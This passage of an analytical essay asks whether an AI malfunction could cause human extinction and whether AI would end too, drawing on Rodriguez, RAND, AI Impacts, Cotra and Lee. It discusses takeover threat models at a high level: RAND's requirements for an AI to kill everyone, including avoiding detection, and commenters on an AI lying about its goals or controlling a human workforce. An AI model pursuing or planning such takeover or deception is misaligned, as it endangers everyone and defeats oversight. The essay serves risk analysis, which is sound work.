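Survivors would probably live in many separate groups, and humanity would die out only if every group did. If each of n groups independently has probability q of dying out, the chance of extinction is qⁿ. Rodriguez applies this to 8 million survivors, assuming a very pessimistic 99 per cent chance that any given group dies out.

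| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Larger groups look more dangerous here only because every group has the same 99 per cent chance of losing everyone, whatever its size. Rodriguez considers that chance implausible for a group of a million people.

The weak point is independence, as she acknowledges. Suppose there is also a probability c that a single event kills every group. The chance of extinction becomes

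c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

If c is just 1 per cent, the figure for 800 groups rises from 0.03 per cent to 1.03 per cent, more than thirty times as high. Adding more groups can't bring it below 1 per cent.

The argument therefore depends on what could kill widely separated groups at about the same time. A drought or a polluted river couldn't do this. An AI fault might reach many places at once while the machines were running, but it has no obvious way to harm a village with no working machines. The remaining candidates are harms that continue after the machines stop, such as a disease that people carry or a lasting change in the climate.

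Rodriguez calls her work a first step. Her estimates are mostly personal judgements, and she spent 5 to 10 hours on whether people could survive the early years without food, water and power systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she may have spent more time on the overall question than anyone else. Her conclusion seems sound for a collapse of infrastructure alone, because her estimate of survivors could be too high by tens of millions and there would still be far more than the minimum. It is much less secure if only hundreds of thousands survive.

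### Later disasters and failure to recover

Humanity could survive the first generation and still die out later. Rodriguez deliberately left extinction through a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation out of her analysis. Even within her third case, she worries that she may have underestimated natural disasters, or that groups might avoid one another for fear of disease and become too small to last.

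RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also warns that a surviving population "will be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). The report says the risk of extinction could therefore be high even if a viable population survived the original disaster.

The danger depends on how long people stay vulnerable. If h is the chance that some disaster wipes them out in any one century, their chance of lasting n centuries is (1 − h)ⁿ. If h were 1 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a population that took 500 years to recover would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving that long, but one that stayed small and vulnerable for 10,000 years would have only a 37 per cent chance.

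The human past suggests that the risk of extinction from natural disasters is much lower than 1 per cent a century. People lived by hunting and gathering for hundreds of thousands of years, and at a 1 per cent risk per century, their chance of lasting even 200,000 years would have been about two in a billion. This evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because only the descendants of survivors can examine the record. Survivors of a collapse might also face dangers that early humans didn't, including weapons and pathogens left over from industrial society.

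Humanity could survive the collapse and still go extinct if later disasters compounded its effects. But this would require a further cause, perhaps thousands of years later, and by then it would be debatable whether the AI failure had caused the extinction.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

A RAND team of an engineer, a mathematician and Vermeer asked how an AI that was trying to kill everyone might succeed. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining three possible routes to extinction.

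Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that people are too numerous and dispersed for the world's roughly 12,000 warheads to target them all. The explosions wouldn't produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and they couldn't irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team could not rule out extinction through engineered disease. An extremely lethal pandemic might kill almost everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find another way to reach them. Vermeer considers reaching them the main obstacle.

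The third route was deliberate, large-scale interference with the climate, or geoengineering. The team concluded that enough of certain greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would leave some habitable places, even if people had to move to the poles. The team called the more powerful gases a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, though The Sociable quotes them as saying it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

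According to RAND, extinction by any of these routes would be implausible unless someone intended it, and very difficult even then. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". He lists four things an AI would need, all of them necessary for its attempt to succeed. An aimless malfunction would lack at least one and probably more.

| What an AI would need, according to RAND | Whether an aimless malfunction would have it |
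|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | No |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Possibly, if people had already connected AI to them |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Only partly; an error can go unnoticed, but it wouldn't adapt when people began to investigate |
| The ability to keep operating without people | No, if it depended on the power supply it had disrupted |

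The last requirement is a particular problem for joint extinction. RAND argues that an AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed, because some people would still be alive. An AI that could do this might also be able to survive indefinitely. For humans and AI systems both to die out, the AI would have to fail only after killing the remaining people, or start a process that could kill them without it.

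RAND's conclusion is based on only three routes to extinction, and a superintelligent AI might find others, as the Existential Risk Observatory points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The Observatory also argues that an AI could take control without killing everyone. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the country's population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

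This is a strong reply about a takeover, but it has little force for a malfunction, because people can't surrender to a fault that shuts down power stations or take orders from it afterwards. The objection about untested routes is more relevant, since an accident could also take a form that RAND didn't consider. RAND did not treat societal collapse as an extinction route in itself, so its finding about accidents applies directly only to the three routes it studied.

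### How a fault might start a war or a pandemic

People could make an AI accident worse by misunderstanding it. If a blackout also cut military communications, a government might think an enemy had begun an attack. A faulty AI system could also give commanders false warnings or bad advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI as already playing a part in nuclear stability, military decision-making and biological research, and as changing how global risks spread and interact.

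A nuclear war would remove one obstacle to extinction, because people would be killing each other deliberately. But the AI fault would first have to affect a nuclear-armed state's communications or decisions, its leaders would have to launch weapons despite their safeguards, and the exchange would have to grow far beyond a few strikes. Even then, RAND and Rodriguez would both expect survivors.

Rodriguez cites a study from the 1980s in which a war using 10,000 megatons of weapons spread lethal fallout over about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. She puts current American and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which would cover 7.5 per cent of that land if the area affected is proportional to the megatons used. Smoke would probably kill more people than fallout, by blocking the sun and causing hunger. In the models she cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius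 in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10 degrees in the Southern. Farming might still be possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa.

A collapse could also make disease much deadlier by cutting off clean water, medicines and hospital care. A failure at a laboratory might release a pathogen. Extinction would still require a disease that killed nearly everyone it infected and reached nearly everyone alive. The collapse would make it harder for a disease to spread that far, because people would travel much less once flights and fuel supplies stopped.

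Conversely, Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that an extreme pandemic could bring down power grids because frightened workers would stay at home. An AI failure and a pandemic could therefore make each other worse, even if neither caused the other.

A malfunction that also leads to war or disease is less likely than a malfunction alone, but more likely to cause extinction if it happens. Without war or disease, a malfunction would almost certainly leave survivors, so these escalations account for much of whatever extinction risk there is.

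### Calculating the risk

Sienicki and Sienicki provide a way to keep the chance of a catastrophe separate from the chance that people survive it. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI played a part. Let p_cat be its probability, and let Q_cat be the chance that, after C, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control. The risk through catastrophe is then

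p_cat × (1 − Q_cat).

For extinction alone, Q_cat can be replaced by Q_bio,cat, the chance that at least some people survive. Like the formula for the five links, the resulting formula uses conditional probabilities, so it doesn't require independence, and it leaves out any extinction that happens without C.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but they warn that any figure must specify a time period, because surviving that long is different from surviving indefinitely. For example, a value of Q_bio,cat based on Rodriguez's judgements would cover about one generation.

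The following numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is 1 per cent, and that people die out afterwards only if two safeguards, outside help and local survival, both fail. Outside help fails if no region keeps working well enough to assist the others, which happens in 10 per cent of catastrophes. Local survival fails if no group anywhere can support itself, which happens in 1 per cent of catastrophes.

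If those failures are independent, both happen in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of catastrophes, so Q_bio,cat is 0.999. The risk of extinction by this route is

0.01 × (1 − 0.999) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that one catastrophe in twenty leads to a nuclear war, which makes it more likely that both safeguards fail. Their overall failure rates remain 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

| | Share of catastrophes | Help fails | Local survival fails | Both fail |
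|---|---|---|---|---|
| With nuclear war | 5% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Without nuclear war | 95% | 5.3% | 0.53% | 0.028% |
| All catastrophes | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.53% |

The two safeguards now fail together in 0.53 per cent of catastrophes instead of 0.1 per cent. This raises the risk of extinction more than fivefold, to 0.01 × 0.0053, or about 1 in 19,000, although neither safeguard fails more often overall.

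There are possible shared causes besides war. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the institutions and infrastructure that prevent a catastrophe may also be needed for recovery. If an AI fault disabled a government's emergency communications, for instance, the government would find it harder both to stop the fault and to deliver food afterwards. Multiplying the separate failure rates for prevention and recovery would again understate the danger.

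In the invented example, about 95 per cent of the extinction risk comes from the one in twenty catastrophes that lead to war. Doubling the chance of war after a collapse would nearly double the total risk if the failure rates in each row stayed the same.

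## Whether AI systems would perish as well

A failure that killed every human would be a joint extinction only if AI systems also ended for good. AI extinction could mean that no AI system is running, that no usable copy of any model's weights is left, or that nobody and nothing can start an AI system again.

A worldwide power cut would stop nearly every AI system without erasing the weights, because disks and tapes keep their contents without power. Overheating might destroy some copies, but the popular open-weight models sit on so many machines that some copies would probably stay readable for years. People can restart a stored model, but if everyone died, it would stay off unless some machine could start it, so humans and AI systems could both go extinct even if the failure deleted no files.

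### Why killing everyone might doom an AI

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that a transformative AI (TAI) that killed everyone in something like today's world would probably destroy itself too. It responds to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate, and its power stations contain many parts that break and need replacing. GPUs last about five to seven years, by AI Impacts' estimate, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step. Much of what their engineers know has never been written down, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

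AI Impacts answers four objections. An AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but it couldn't be confident until it had tried, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't solve the problem, since most people have such hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. The AI might practise first, but people would notice it making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might force or persuade experts to keep working, but it would have to do this with all the relevant experts, in many countries.

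The last objection is that an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts concedes this is possible. But the usual reason for expecting an AI to kill everyone is that it would have long-term goals and seek resources to pursue them, and it would need to survive to do that. Without such goals, it would have less reason to kill people.

A reader replied under the post that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, but that AI Impacts had overstated the obstacles. The reader said AI Impacts had missed obvious partial solutions because it never looked at the problems as an AI trying to solve them would. Commenters on the forum LessWrong suggested that the AI might find a much simpler way to make chips, control a small human workforce, or start with enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to do the repairs. Another commenter thought an AI able to kill everyone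 in an instant must already have made itself independent of people.

These replies weaken the argument as applied to a superintelligence, but they do much less to weaken the claim that today's AI depends on people. One of the critics accepts that claim, and expects that even a greedy AI would keep some humans around, possibly for generations, because that would take the fewest resources.

### A malfunction has no reason to hold back

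AI systems depend on people, and AI Impacts argues that this gives a planning AI a motive to spare them. A malfunctioning AI would depend on people just as much but have no such motive. A competent plan is therefore unlikely to end in the extinction of both, but an accident that killed all humans would most likely end the AI systems too.

One LessWrong commenter describes a case between the two, a "nuclear meltdown rather than nuclear war". It involves a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent whose creator told it to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of a villainous AI without working out the consequences, and gains control of enough computing, communications and power to cause a disaster. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the people who used to provide it, but nobody is there and the phones don't work. The commenter thinks this kind of disaster could come sooner than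 others because the AI would need to be able to do great harm but not to look after itself. The commenter doesn't explain how such a system would reach every human, which RAND thought would require an AI to keep working after society had collapsed.

### What would stop first

In the five-link chain, infrastructure fails before most people die, so most AI systems would already be off by the time the last human died. A less realistic case, in which every human vanished at once and left all the equipment intact, shows how long the machines could keep running without people.

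*When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, written by SDStaff Una for the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, gives a detailed but informal estimate of how long the grid would run without operators. Una had spent many months in power station control rooms and found that a coal plant needs an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Many unattended coal plants would therefore shut down within 12 to 18 hours. Pipelines might keep gas plants supplied for one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and most hydroelectric plants for days or weeks.

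But power plants on a shared grid can cause one another to fail, as when more than 265 failed within hours in August 2003. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours and that only a few isolated sites would have it after a week. Coal supplied about half of American electricity when Una wrote, far more than it does now, so the details are out of date. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicts that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within a day.

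Data centres have batteries for short power cuts and generators for longer ones. Most operators still use diesel generators, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) reports up to 48 hours of fuel on site. The European Data Centre Association's *Data Centres Fuel Storage* (2020) puts the minimum for Tier certification, an industry rating of reliability, at 12 hours. If the grid lasted a day and the diesel two more, an ordinary data centre would stop after about three days.

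Cooling could fail sooner. If a component draws power P, has mass m and needs c joules to warm each kilogram by one degree, then without cooling its temperature rises at a rate of

P / (m × c).

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies this to a 25-kilogram unit that draws 5,000 watts, with c equal to 500. The unit warms by 0.4 degrees a second, so a safety margin of 25 degrees lasts about a minute. For a single high-power chip, Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* puts the time at under a second, though Vertiv sells equipment to prevent such overheating. The chip then shuts itself down, which prevents damage but stops its work.

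Restarting the cooling may also need people. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* describes cases in Sydney where the water became so hot during an outage that the chillers were hard to restart. After Hurricane Sandy cut the power to Lower Manhattan in 2012, one data centre ran on generators for three days before they began to falter. Staff switched off part of the cooling to keep the rest of the site running, and the data centre overheated, according to ACHR News' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off now what* (2013).

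| What the machines need | How long it might last without people |
|---|---|
| Safe chip temperature, once coolant stops | Under a second to about a minute |
| Diesel at a data centre, once the grid fails | 12 to 48 hours |
| Power from most of the North American grid | About 24 hours |
| Power from an isolated hydroelectric plant | Days or weeks |
| Working processors | Years |

Electricity and cooling would run out long before the processors wore out. Hardware failure would matter only for machines with their own lasting power supply.

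### Machines on solar power

National Geographic suggests that a small local grid with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. An open-weight model left running on a computer there might stay on long after the big data centres had lost power. In that case, AI would not yet be extinct, even in the weakest sense.

The computer would eventually break. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. If a share f of machines failed each month and nobody repaired them, the share left after n months would be

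(1 − f)ⁿ.

After five years, 30 per cent of the machines would remain at the lower rate and 5 per cent at the higher. A group of 1,000 would be down to its last machine after roughly 11 to 28 years. These figures are only a guide, because machines in a quiet solar-powered building would work less hard than IBM's but run for longer than most operators allow, and their batteries would wear out.

Meta's records suggest that the processors themselves would last somewhat longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, 58.7 per cent of them caused by GPU problems. That is about one problem per GPU every ten years, and not all of these problems are permanent.

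Software can keep a large cluster running for a while by removing machines that fail. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training run on 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Automation handled many of these interruptions, but 37 came from numerical errors on seven machines, and people often had to investigate such errors by hand, which took from several hours to several days. This kind of automation also only slows the cluster's decline, because each removal leaves fewer machines.

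Isolated machines could delay the end of AI by years or decades, but they couldn't prevent it unless they controlled something that could make repairs. A sufficiently capable AI with a few robots might use salvaged car parts to build more robots, and take panels and chips from abandoned buildings. The main doubt is that each rebuilt robot might be clumsier than the last. The supply of old chips would also run out unless the robots learned to make new ones.

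### What self-sufficiency would take

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a demanding test of independence from people. An AI population, including the chips, power stations, factories and robots it needs, is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that robots would have to maintain the power supply and buildings, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new power stations. Over longer periods, the AI would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect itself from hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

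AI systems could avoid extinction without growing in number, as long as they replaced what broke. But even replacement requires nearly the whole chain of mines, factories and power stations. If people were still doing the physical work when they died, even an AI intelligent enough to run that chain might not be able to build and position enough robots before the power failed.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

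Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree mainly about robots and unwritten knowledge. Cotra believes humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their control software isn't good enough, so better AI would quickly make existing designs more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is a problem too. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need a new motor after a week. He points to a company whose delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere six years earlier but still hadn't.

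Lee also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the kind of knowledge these workers have because automating chip production would be profitable, and that a generally intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

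Lee thinks specialised machines might not close the gap, because companies often find it cheaper to automate 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. If a needed material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the remaining 1 per cent. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could do these remaining tasks, and that AI might skip conventional robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

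Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how that number changes. A falling number would be more informative than most measures of AI ability because it would directly indicate how close AI systems were to being able to outlast people.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector going without people. She doesn't think AI has reached it even in AI research, where she expects progress would stop within weeks if agents replaced all the human staff. Adequacy in producing AI, which includes producing chips and power, would come later. At roughly that point, human extinction would no longer automatically end AI.

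The effect on joint extinction can be written as a formula. Suppose a failure has killed everyone. Let s be the chance that self-sufficient AI existed when it began, and v the chance that such AI survives the failure. The chance that AI ends too is then

1 − s × v.

If v is 0.8, an invented figure, and s is 0.5, as Cotra's forecast would roughly imply for 2036, the chance that AI systems would perish too is 60 per cent. If s is 0.1, Lee's upper limit for about 20 years from now, the chance is 92 per cent. These values of s may be too low, because a world with enough robots to run its own industry would also have more machines capable of killing people. Self-sufficient AI would then be more common among the futures in which everyone dies than the forecasts suggest.

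As AI systems become more self-sufficient, the likelier outcome of a self-propagating failure shifts from joint extinction to AI outliving humanity, but people become no safer. A fault that spread to self-sufficient machines would lose one of its natural limits, because the machines could keep running after the human power industry was gone.

### Whether a destructive fault stops itself

A fault that disables its hosts removes the machines it needs to spread, so disabling a host has the same effect on the reproduction number, R, as cleaning it. The figures in the table come from applying the earlier formulas for R and the final size of an outbreak to a worm that doubles every three days when nothing interferes.

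| Days before the host stops working | R | Outcome from one infected machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | Dies out after about 1.3 infections on average |
| 4 | 0.92 | Dies out after about 13 on average |
| 10 | 2.3 | A large outbreak would reach about 86% of vulnerable machines |
| 30 | 6.9 | A large outbreak would reach nearly all of them |

The argument therefore holds for a fault that does its damage quickly, which would also attract attention. It fails when the damage comes long after infection, as with a payload that waits for a fixed date. An accident could have a similar result if a flaw spread unnoticed and a later event triggered it everywhere, much as CrowdStrike's flaw did no harm for months. Harmful payloads already spread less well between agents when models detect the harm, but a flaw that hasn't yet done anything may leave a model with nothing to detect.

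A fault could also damage the grid without damaging its hosts. Most hosts in the blackout area would then stop once their backup generators ran out of diesel, which would limit further spread there but not in places that still had power.

An outbreak that ends early would spare many AI systems, and in most cases people too. But if people died anyway, the uninfected systems would stop running a few days after their operators died. A fault could therefore end all AI systems without infecting every one, as long as they all depend on people.

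### Whether alien silence is evidence

Astronomers have searched for signs of technology around other stars for about 60 years and found none. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI may be the reason. Garrett proposes that civilisations develop dangerous AI before they can settle a second planet, and so last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to use radio. This would make AI a Great Filter, an obstacle that stops almost all life from becoming an advanced, lasting civilisation.

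He uses the Drake equation to estimate N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we might detect. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by the shares of them that lead to planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by L, the lifetime of a civilisation in years. With optimistic values for the biological terms, N is about 0.01 × L, which gives only one or two civilisations at a time if L is 100 to 200 years.

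The standard objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist and might be easier to detect than they were. Garrett himself notes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that it would be hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and autonomous industry never sent out at least some quiet probes. Such probes might be hard to detect, so their apparent absence is weak evidence that none exist.

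The objection doesn't apply to joint extinction, because nothing would be left to build probes. In one of Garrett's scenarios, AI in weapon systems helps to cause a nuclear war that destroys both the biological civilisation and its machines. But the silence doesn't support this explanation over others. Garrett acknowledges that many biologists prefer values for the biological terms that are many orders of magnitude smaller. If those terms multiplied to one in a million instead of one in ten, even civilisations that lasted a million years would give an N of only 0.1. The galaxy would then be quiet even if no civilisation had ever built an AI.
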